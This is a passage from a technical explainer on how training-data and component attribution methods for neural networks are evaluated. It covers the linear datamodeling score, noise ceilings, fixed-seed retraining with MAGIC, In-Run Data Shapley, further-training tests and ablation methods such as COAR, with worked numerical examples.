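The attribution puts only the top two pairs in the wrong order when compared with the averages. It scores 0.77 when compared with single runs, because seed noise has changed the order of other pairs as well.

The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding 3 to every score does too, because all the subsets are the same size. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that an example with a positive score helps, or that one with twice the score matters twice as much. The LDS also doesn't test how examples combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different functions of the training subset can give the same individual scores, and so the same LDS.

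### Why TRAK averages over several models

Fitting a datamodel directly is close to the best way to get a high LDS, since it optimises almost the same thing, but it takes a huge number of trainings. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to come close with far fewer. TRAK treats a trained network as if its output were linear in its weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and applies a classical leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It then averages over several networks and sets small scores to zero. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, it matched datamodels at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time. (Part of the match is by design, as Park and colleagues chose the cut-off for small scores that gave the highest LDS.)

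TRAK averages over networks because of what it is meant to predict. When two networks trained on the same data differ because of their seeds, the data can't explain the difference, so Park and colleagues smooth it out. They also train each network on a different random subset to handle duplicates. In the example with two copies, a network trained on all the data has always seen both, while one trained on half the data often has only one and so depends on it.

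Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. Let $c$ be the variance that an attribution method's own randomness adds to its predictions, divided by the variance of its average predictions across subsets. With scores averaged over $E$ models, the correlation with the true average output is roughly

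$$\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + c/E}},$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation for an unlimited number of models. Vary and colleagues estimated $c$ from small ensembles, often just two models, and could predict the LDS of larger ones to within 0.01.

But this formula treats every difference between models as noise, and some may be real. Suppose one network learned to recognise a breed of dog mostly from photograph A and another mostly from photograph B. An attribution that credits A for the first network and B for the second is right both times, but one that splits the credit evenly gets a better LDS. *ExPLAIND* (2025) makes this point about its own scores, which trace the data's influence on one training run, while LDS tests influence on the average run.

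An attribution can even come from a different model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of much larger ones. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the large network and 0.19 with scores from networks a thousand times smaller. This helps people who choose training data using models that take less compute. It also means that an attribution can score nearly as well as others without using the weights of the model it is meant to explain.

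*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes averaging as the usual remedy for seed noise and lists some versions that need less compute, such as using several checkpoints from one training run or applying dropout to one finished model. These reduce the noise within a run, but the models being averaged all share that run's initial weights, so any effects specific to those weights probably stay in the average.

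### The highest score a perfect predictor can reach

Even an attribution that predicts the average output perfectly won't score 1, because the tester compares it with a noisy mean of a few runs. The highest expected score is called the noise ceiling.

Write the output of one run on subset $S$ as $F(S) + \varepsilon$, where $F(S)$ is the average over seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the seed's contribution, with mean zero. Suppose $F(S)$ varies over subsets with variance 1 and the runs add variance 3. The mean of $R$ independent runs then has variance $1 + 3/R$. Its covariance with $F(S)$ is still 1, because the noise is unrelated to the subset's average. A perfect predictor outputs $F(S)$ itself, so its correlation with the mean of $R$ runs is

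$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times (1 + 3/R)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3/R}}.$$

The ceiling is 0.50 with one run per subset, 0.71 with three and 0.89 with twelve. Using more subsets doesn't raise the ceiling and only reduces how much the estimate varies around it.

For an imperfect predictor, the ceiling acts as a multiplier. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance and $\rho$ is the predictor's correlation with the true average, Vary and colleagues show that the expected score with many subsets is

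$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

An LDS therefore means little without $R$. With $\lambda = 3$, a method that scores 0.40 against single runs has a true correlation of 0.80, while one that scores 0.50 against the mean of twelve runs has a true correlation of only 0.56, so choosing by the published scores would select the worse method.

(The derivation uses ordinary correlation, while LDS uses ranks. For normally distributed outputs the difference is small: 0.50 becomes 0.48.)

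Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ in three common benchmarks: an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT fine-tuned on a question-answering task called QNLI, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). Putting their median values into the formula gives these approximate ceilings:

| Benchmark | $\lambda$ | $R = 1$ | $R = 3$ | $R = 5$ | $R = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
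| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The noise is probably lower for the two language models because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The ratio depends on the benchmark's subsets as well as the network, because removing more data usually changes the average output more.

The ceiling helps in judging why a score is low. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. The ceiling there is about 0.96, so seed noise in the retrained models explains very little of the shortfall. They used EK-FAC, a method based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example from the gradients and curvature of the loss. What influence functions measure in neural networks is disputed. On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues got a peak score of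 0.21, which they blame partly on the attribution method and partly on randomness in training. Working out how much is due to each would require an estimate of $\lambda$ for their networks.

### Getting a more reliable score

The tester can correct for the ceiling with as few as two runs per subset, because the spread between runs on the same subset gives an estimate of the noise variance. In the example above, the means of two runs would have a variance of $1 + 3/2 = 2.5$ across subsets. Subtracting the estimated noise variance of $3/2$ leaves the signal variance of 1, which the tester uses in place of 2.5 when computing the correlation. Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction in 1904.

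Without Vary and colleagues' correction, a fixed number of trainings has to be split between more subsets and more runs per subset. Five hundred trainings could cover 500 subsets with one run each, which gives a precise estimate of a score that is too low. Using 25 subsets with twenty runs each brings the score close to the correct value, but the estimate is rougher. On CIFAR-10, even twenty runs per subset left more bias than the correction did with two. Across the three benchmarks, Vary and colleagues could also reproduce the conventional five-run score with one-half to one-fifth as many trainings.

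Using few subsets causes a separate bias, because the rank correlation in a small sample differs slightly, on average, from the true one. Averaging over many test examples doesn't remove this bias. With a correction for it, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS on CIFAR-10 as 96 did without the correction.

The remaining errors can be larger than the difference between two good methods. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated their entire CIFAR-10 experiment five times with new seeds, including the retraining and the attributions. Their method measures how the losses on two examples change together as the weights vary near their trained values. It scored slightly above EK-FAC on smaller training sets and slightly below it on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both methods clearly beat TRAK in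 this setup, so the LDS could distinguish them from a weaker method but not always from each other.

An attribution method's accuracy can also depend on its settings. The survey by Deng, Hu and colleagues notes that influence functions become much less accurate when damping, a constant that stabilises a matrix inversion, is too small. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) argues that trying several values and keeping the one with the best LDS takes too much computation for routine tuning, because LDS and similar measures can require hundreds or thousands of trainings. Kreer and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method's LDS was stable over a wide range of settings for images, though they found good settings harder to identify for language models. A fair comparison should put the same effort into tuning each method, and should use different retrained models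 for tuning and for the final score.

### How noisy is the effect of one example?

LDS removes half the data at once, but people often want to know the effect of a single example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured leave-one-out effects directly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used two tiny datasets, with 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 500 training images from CIFAR-10, so that they could test every pair of a training and a test image. For each training image, they collected 50 models trained with it and 50 without it, taking the last five checkpoints from ten runs for each set. They then tested whether the average change in loss on each test image differed from zero.

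The table gives the average p-value over all pairs for a small convolutional network. A low value means the effect is distinguishable from the noise.

| Dataset | Different initial weights | Different batch order only |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

When the initial weights varied, most effects were indistinguishable from noise. Varying the batch order added less noise. Effects were harder to detect in larger models. On the digits, with only the batch order varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with one more layer in the network, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

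These p-values are only a rough guide. Their average is 0.692, but a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no training image had any effect. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues compared every model trained with the image to every model trained without it, even though the models came in pairs with the same initial weights. Much of what they counted as noise may cancel within a pair. For a question about the training algorithm, though, variation between initial weights should count as noise.

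On a normal dataset, measuring the effect of leaving out one example can take thousands of training runs. If the output has a standard deviation of 1 across runs and leaving out the example changes its average by 0.05, the difference between the average of $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing that error to half the effect takes 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it.

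Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a clear and consistent effect in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting and testing attributions only on such pairs. This makes the test more reliable but narrower, because success on the clearest cases doesn't show that a method works on the rest. They also warn that a stable attribution may not be accurate. One method, which compares the directions of two gradients, gave nearly the same answer for every seed, although the true effect varied a great deal. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects.

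A method can look good or bad depending on whether the test removes single examples or large subsets. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine attribution methods both ways. On logistic regression, where training has essentially one solution, all nine beat random scores in both tests. On neural networks, none beat random scores at predicting leave-one-out effects, but six did on LDS, and TRAK did much better. Noise in the leave-one-out results probably explains much of the difference. The two tests also measure the effects of different removals, as the duplicate photographs showed, so a method could be perfect on one test and still do poorly on the other.

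### What happens to the whole distribution

Leave-one-out tests and LDS both look for changes in the average output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask instead how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They define the influence of an example as a difference between the distributions with and without it, and the user chooses how to measure that difference:

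- **Mean influence** is the change in the average output.
- **Variance influence** is the change in the variance between runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance between the two distributions. With equal numbers of runs, it comes from sorting both sets of outputs, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

Suppose four runs on the full data all output 5. Without example A, they all output 4. Without example B, they output 2, 2, 8 and 8.

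| Removed | Outputs | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 0 | +9 | 3 |

A test based on averages would find that B has no influence, although without B no run gives the old answer.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in a small regression problem with one input variable. They trained many networks on the full data and looked at their outputs for one test input. Removing the 30th data point, $x_{30}$, shifted the average output the most, but removing its neighbour, $x_{31}$, changed the distribution of outputs the most, as measured by Wasserstein distance. Without $x_{31}$, the average moved only modestly, but the outputs varied much more from one network to another. Presumably $x_{31}$ had constrained the fitted curves near the test input, and without it, networks trained from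 different seeds fit that region differently.

Retraining many times for every example would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates the new distribution of outputs from the old one. For each model in a trained set, it differentiates through the training run to estimate how the final weights would have changed if the example had counted for less. This gives a second set of outputs to compare with the first. On a concrete-strength dataset, the estimated outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, the method identified training images whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

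Someone who plans to retrain regularly could use this to find examples that make the results less repeatable. A lender, for instance, might accept slightly lower average accuracy if applicants near the threshold got the same decision from each new model. Mean-based attribution can't find such examples. Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a version of distributional attribution that measures only the shift in the mean, so it can't find them either.

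Checking these predictions takes more runs than checking an average. For normally distributed outputs, the standard error of a variance estimated from $R$ runs is $\sqrt{2/(R-1)}$ times the true variance, or about 71% of it with five runs and 20% with fifty. The five runs per subset that Park and colleagues used for LDS would provide very little information about a change in spread.

Even the full distribution doesn't show how any one run would change. Suppose half of the runs classify an image correctly, and removing a training example makes those runs wrong and the others right. The mean and variance stay the same, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is zero, even though every run's answer has changed. To detect this, the tester has to compare each run with the one trained from the same seed without that example.

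## Testing a data attribution for one particular model

Three common tests measure what a training example did to one trained model, rather than its average effect over many seeds. The tester can repeat the original training run without the example, record each example's effect during the run, or train the finished model a little further with and without the example. These tests need different access to the model and can give different results for the same example.

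### Repeating the run with an example switched off

Fixed-seed retraining is closest to what people usually mean when they ask what would have happened without an example. Ilyas and Engstrom give every training example $i$ an importance weight $w_i$, which multiplies its loss. At step $t$ the optimiser then uses the gradient

$$g_t = \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \, \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch, $z_i$ is the example and $\theta_t$ stands for the network's parameters at that step. In the original run, every importance weight is 1. To remove a set of examples $S$, the tester changes their importance weights to 0 and repeats the run with the same initial parameters and the same batches. If $f(w)$ is the measurement of interest, such as the loss on one test image, the effect of the removal is

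$$\Delta(S) = f(\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1}_S) - f(\mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\mathbf{1}_S$ has ones only for the examples in $S$.

Deleting the examples from the dataset would seem simpler, but it would also change the later batches. Suppose a program goes through eight examples in a shuffled order, two at a time, and the tester wants to remove example 7:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
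|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Example 7 deleted from the list | 3, 1 | 5, 8 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| Example 7 given weight zero | 3 | 1, 5 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |

Deleting example 7 from the training data moves every later example forward one place. The new model then differs from the old one partly because example 7 is missing and partly because the batches have changed. Setting the example's weight to zero instead removes only its contribution. Importance weights can also take values between 0 and 1, so we can differentiate with respect to them.

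Fixing the random choices also removes the variance between seeds, which is the irreducible part of the prediction error. A better method can reduce the error that remains. The tester therefore needs only one run per subset, and the noise ceiling is 1. But the tester also needs the training code, the data, a record of every random choice, and hardware that reproduces the original arithmetic.

### Differentiating through the whole run

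Repeating the run for every set of examples would take far too much computation. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, predicts the results from a derivative:

$$\Delta(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w = \mathbf{1}}.$$

The derivative measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in an example's importance weight. Earlier influence-function methods approximate it for neural networks, but MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through training:

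1. Calculate how the measurement changes with the final parameters.
2. Reload the state and the batch from the last training step, and calculate how much each example in that batch affected the measurement through that step.
3. Calculate how the measurement depends on the state before that step.
4. Repeat for each earlier step, and add up every example's contributions.

The program stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest, because storing all of them would need too much memory. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can score more test images with little extra computation, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one.

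*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. One backward pass can process a weighted sum of many test losses, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The method runs fewer passes than there are test outputs, each on a carefully chosen sum, and estimates the scores for each output from the results. The estimates are not exact, but they are more accurate than those from alternative methods using the same compute on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

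Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with LDS, but with every seed fixed. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Some of this gap arises because TRAK, one of the earlier methods, is meant to predict the average run rather than one particular run.

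MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which LDS doesn't measure. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to draw them on the same plot. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed examples rose towards 20%, because the derivative gives a linear approximation around the full dataset, and the true effect departs further from it as more examples are removed.

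### Runs that a derivative can't predict

The derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to the importance weights. Raising a weight by 0.02, for example, should change the output about twice as much as raising it by 0.01. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines fail this condition, and that when they do, no method that adds up scores for single examples can predict the effect of removing examples well.

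They get around this by changing the training routine. For example, they add a small constant inside a square root in Adam, a widely used optimiser, to keep the derivative from growing out of control. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and use the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those steps. If the deployed model came from a routine that wasn't smooth, an auditor can get exact derivatives for a smoother version of the routine, but those describe a different model.

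Long runs are harder still. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and attributed their ability to solve a kind of two-step problem missing from the training data. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as MAGIC worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed.

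Limiting the size of the derivative at each step made the scores finite, but they were still inaccurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, so the true LDS could be moderate, but it is clearly far below the 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

The method worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved states of a larger model, trained it for 100 more steps on new data, and applied the method to only those steps. They did this in four windows, placed before, during and after the model learned the skill. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. This is good evidence that the method works over short periods, but it doesn't show which data gave the finished model its ability, because the windows leave out almost all of the training.

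### A rerun is another model

Retraining with the same seed but one example switched off matches the original run until the point where that example first appeared. After that, the parameters differ, and the result is a different network that may also answer unrelated questions differently. Fixed-seed retraining therefore compares the deployed model with a separately trained one, whereas a deletion test removes something from the deployed model itself.

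The comparison still concerns one particular run, but its usefulness depends on how stable training is. In a stable run, removing an example has a limited effect, which reflects what the network learned from it. In an unstable run, almost any small disturbance can change the course of training, so the measured effect is real but has little to do with the example's content. A tester can check for this by removing examples unrelated to the output, or by lowering one importance weight from 1 to 0.99. If these changes move the output as much as removing the original example did, the effect is not specific to that example.

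Even accurate scores may apply only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. Averaging such scores over seeds to answer an algorithm-level question could therefore take many runs. If the scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.09, the average of $E$ runs has a correlation of

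$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09E}{1 + 0.09(E-1)}}$$

with the average over unlimited runs. It takes 43 runs to reach 0.9.

The categories of influential data were more consistent across runs than the individual blocks. In each run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, typically at more than twice their share of the data. Lee and colleagues also deleted whole categories and continued training with three seeds each. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. Worked examples were the only category written in the same format as the test, so some of this effect may come from learning the format. An engineer can expect a new run to need worked examples, but can't expect it to depend on the same individual blocks.

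### Keeping accounts during the run

A tester who controls the original training can record each example's effect at every step, without retraining. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If the training examples join a group one at a time, an example's Shapley value is the average change in the group's result when it joins, taken over every possible order.

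In the older version, the group's result is the performance of a model trained on the examples that have joined so far, so each group requires training a new model. The value describes an example's average contribution to models trained on many different subsets, and it can be noisy if training is random. Wang and colleagues recommend this version because it suits questions about the learning process in general and works with any training algorithm.

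In-Run Data Shapley applies the same rule to one training step at a time. Suppose that only the examples in $S$, a part of the batch, had contributed to step $t$. With step size $\eta_t$, the new parameters would have been

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),$$

and the result to be shared is the immediate change in the loss on a chosen validation example $v$:

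$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S), v) - \ell(\theta_t, v).$$

For small steps, a straight-line approximation gives each example's share without trying every subset. Adding the shares over the run gives

$$\phi_z \approx -\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, v) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

An example gets a negative score when its gradient points in the same direction as the validation example's, meaning that it lowered the validation loss. A second-order version adds a term that accounts for curvature and the other examples in the batch, so near-copies in the same batch share the credit.

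The first-order version takes hardly any longer than normal training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long. Both have to run while the model is training, and the tester must choose the validation examples beforehand. If a question comes up later, the tester can only approximate the scores from saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training.

### Why the accounts don't predict a removal

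A two-step training run shows the difference between an example's recorded contribution and the effect of leaving it out. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0. Examples A and B are identical, each with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, and the validation example has the same loss. With a step size of 0.5, training on A moves $\theta$ to 0.5, and training on B then moves it to 0.75. The validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

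| | A, used in step 1 | B, used in step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run score, first-order | −0.500 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| In-Run score, second-order | −0.375 | −0.094 | −0.469 |
| Rise in final loss if the run is repeated without it | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |

The second-order scores are exact here because the loss is quadratic, so they add up to the total fall in loss. The first-order scores are too large because the steps are large. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order approximation to a step's effect was generally within 10% and the second-order one within 4%.

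A's second-order score is four times B's, but removing either one has the same effect. Without A, the parameter is still 0 when training reaches B, so B has a larger gradient and moves it to 0.5, making up for most of what A would have done. B's score doesn't reflect this because it is computed from $\theta = 0.5$, a value that A produced.

Each step's result is the change in loss if that step had used only a subset of the data. Wang and colleagues describe the sum of these results the same way, but the description doesn't hold for the whole run. For B alone, the sum is −0.094, while a real run on B alone changes the loss by −0.375.

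The two tests can give opposite results on whether an example helped. Suppose the training run is the same but the validation loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 0.5)^2$. A moves the parameter exactly to the best value and gets a score of −0.125, then B overshoots and gets 0.031. If A is left out, B moves the parameter to 0.5 and the final loss is zero instead of 0.031. So A reduced the loss when the run used it, but the final model would have been better without it.

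To predict the effect of a removal, a method has to follow the change through all the later steps. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the effect of removing an example from one step $s$ of a run and leaving every other batch unchanged. The rise in the final loss is approximately

$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z),$$

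where $\theta_T$ are the final parameters and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss at step $k$. The product in brackets, which In-Run scores leave out, describes how later training shrinks or amplifies the example's original effect. With the original validation loss, the formula gives 0.5 × (−0.25) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.0625 for A. The factor of 0.5 for the bracket means that half of A's effect on the parameter survives B's step. MAGIC gives the same figure, because A appears only once. The true effect is 0.094, and the estimate is too low because removing A removes half of the data.

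### Checking the accounts

The most direct check on an In-Run score is to take one training step with the example and one without it, and compare the losses immediately afterwards. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to show that the scores have to match the optimiser. The original formula assumes plain gradient steps, while Adam rescales them using earlier gradients. In a run with Adam, the original scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured one-step effects, and the corrected scores had a correlation above 0.99. This shows that the corrected scores are accurate for each step, but it doesn't show that they predict how the model would have turned out without the example.

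Ding and colleagues also estimated the older, retraining-based Shapley values under both optimisers and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. This is plausible, but the estimates are noisy, and two sets from the same optimiser might also correlate weakly.

Other checks involve training new models. Wang and colleagues scored the text in a GPT-2 training run, then trained a new model without the text that had a harmful score (about 16% of the total by the second-order version). The new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result is useful for choosing data for the next run, but it is weaker evidence that the scores explain the first run, because scores that only identified low-quality text could produce the same improvement.

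### Training the finished model further

Outsiders can rarely repeat or record the original run. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | Available test | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm | Retrain on changed data | The algorithm, or one run if the tester can repeat its random choices |
| Checkpoints and details such as step sizes | Trace each example's effect through training | One training run |
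| The final model only | Train further with and without the example | How sensitive the finished model is to the example |

Wei and colleagues say that access to the algorithm leads to an attribution for the algorithm. MAGIC is an exception because it uses that access and a record of the random choices to explain one particular model. All three levels require the tester to have the training data, which publishers of downloadable models often keep private.

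With only the final parameters $\theta^f$, the tester makes two copies of the model. One trains further on the full dataset $D$ and the other on $D_{-i}$, which leaves out example $i$. If $g$ is the output being explained and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, the score is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[g\big(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}, \xi)\big) - g\big(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big)\Big],$$

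where $\xi$ stands for the random choices in the further training, mainly the order of the examples.

The comparison with a copy trained further on all the data is necessary because most networks haven't fully converged when training stops. Suppose the loss on a test image is 0.40 in the finished model, 0.36 after further training on all the data, and 0.37 after further training without example $i$. Comparing 0.37 with 0.40 would make leaving out the example look helpful. The adjusted score is 0.37 − 0.36 = 0.01, so leaving it out hurts slightly.

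This formula averages over seeds, but the score is still specific to one model, because every copy starts from the same trained parameters and the seeds affect only what happens afterwards. Averaging over seeds makes a result algorithm-level only if the starting model also varies with the seed.

Wei and colleagues used this score to judge eight gradient-based attribution methods that need less compute. They trained networks on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and a set of film-review sentences, and left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, with 100 random seeds for each. To leave an example out, they subtracted a small share of its loss in every batch, so that its total weight over a full pass through the data was about zero. For the film-review sentences alone, this took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

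The simplest method takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient at the final parameters. In-Run Data Shapley adds up this same quantity over the training steps. At first, the single dot product was among the methods that agreed best with further training, but the agreement faded as the further training went on. Influence functions, which also use curvature, agreed more steadily, and their agreement sometimes rose, but it never reached the highest level of the simpler methods. None of the methods agreed well with further training on the images or sentences.

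This pattern makes sense because the gradient gives the direction of the next small step and becomes out of date as the parameters move. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that the dot product at a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the effects of removing data in their 100-step windows. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how much further training the tester does, just as it depends on the replacement value in a deletion test. Wei and colleagues do not settle how much further training is right.

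### Sensitivity is not past contribution

Further training with and without an example shows how much the example would help the model from now on, which may have little to do with how the model originally learned. In the two-step example, the finished model has $\theta = 0.75$. Suppose we train it further on A and B together, adding their gradients and using a step size of 0.1, and compare this with training on B alone. The difference in validation loss is 0.005 after one step, 0.008 after three and less than 0.001 after twenty. The difference disappears because training on B alone also eventually brings $\theta$ to 1. By contrast, repeating the original two steps without A raised the loss by 0.094.

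For models such as linear regression, whose loss usually has a single lowest point, this distinction disappears if training runs to the end, because further training and training from scratch reach the same parameters. Neural networks generally have no such guarantee. On two small regression datasets, Wei and colleagues found almost no agreement between the gradient-based scores and the effects of leaving one example out and training a network from scratch. Leave-one-out effects are noisy, which may explain some of this, but the same methods had agreed much better with the results of further training.

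The finished parameters also don't determine how the model learned. If the two-step run had used B first and then A, it would have ended at the same $\theta = 0.75$, but B would have had the larger In-Run score. An auditor with only the finished model could not tell which example came first. Further training gives A and B equal scores in both cases, because those scores depend only on the finished parameters and the training that follows.

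A publisher who wants to know whether its articles helped to produce a chatbot needs a record of the training run or a way to repeat it. Finding out what the chatbot would have been like without the articles requires rerunning the training without them, because accounts of the original run can give the wrong sign for the articles' effect. A company that plans to fine-tune a downloaded model wants to know how the model will respond, and can test that directly by training it further.

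## Testing a component attribution: switching a part off or training without it

Component attributions often score filters in an image classifier or attention heads in a language model. Each filter detects one small pattern across the whole picture. For each word, an attention head weighs the words before it and adds a mix of their information to the residual stream, the running representation that every later layer takes as input. A tester can switch off a filter or a head in a trained network, so most tests of component attributions leave the weights frozen.

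### What to put in place of a part

Researchers call switching a part off "ablation". The tester overwrites the output of some parts, reruns the network on the same input and measures how the result changes. The usual replacements are zero, the part's average output over a dataset, and its output on some other input.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of its heads, and one head contributes 12 on the sentence being explained, 10 on average, and 7 on another sentence. Replacing its output with zero lowers the result by 12, replacing it with the average lowers the result by 2, and replacing it with the output from the other sentence lowers the result by 5. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that always contributes 10 therefore scores 10 under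 zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation.

Neither replacing a component's output with zeros (zero ablation) nor replacing it with its average (mean ablation) is clearly better. Zeros can put later layers in states that never occur in normal use, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends averages as a partial remedy. But in the experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

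The tester also has to decide which later effects of removing a part to include. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two ways to ablate an attention head. A full ablation lets the removal affect every later part of the network. A pattern-preserving ablation keeps the attention that later heads give each word the same as in the intact network, so the test excludes the removed head's effect on that attention.

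If switching off a part has little effect, that doesn't prove the network ignores it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most made little difference. But *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) points out that some transformers contain backup parts that become active only when the main one fails. Switching off either one may then change little, even though the intact network uses the main part all the time.

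### Predicting the effect of many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, propose a method that ablates many parts at once. They call it COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one image:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed share of the network's components.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the network on the image and record the margin for the correct class.
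3. Restore the weights and repeat with many other random sets.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which components were left on. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.
5. Draw new random sets, ablate them, and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual margins.

They applied it to three image classifiers:

| Network and data | Component | Number of components | Share switched off | Random sets |
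|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

The average correlation on fresh ablations was 0.74 for CIFAR-10 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. It fell only slightly when more components were switched off than during fitting. On CIFAR-10, it was still 0.68 with 15% of the filters off.

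The best alternative on the ResNet-50, switching off each filter alone and adding up the effects, reached 0.34. A frozen network has no seed noise, so the low figure must come from interactions between filters. Switching off a filter has a different effect in an intact network than in one where more than a thousand others are already off.

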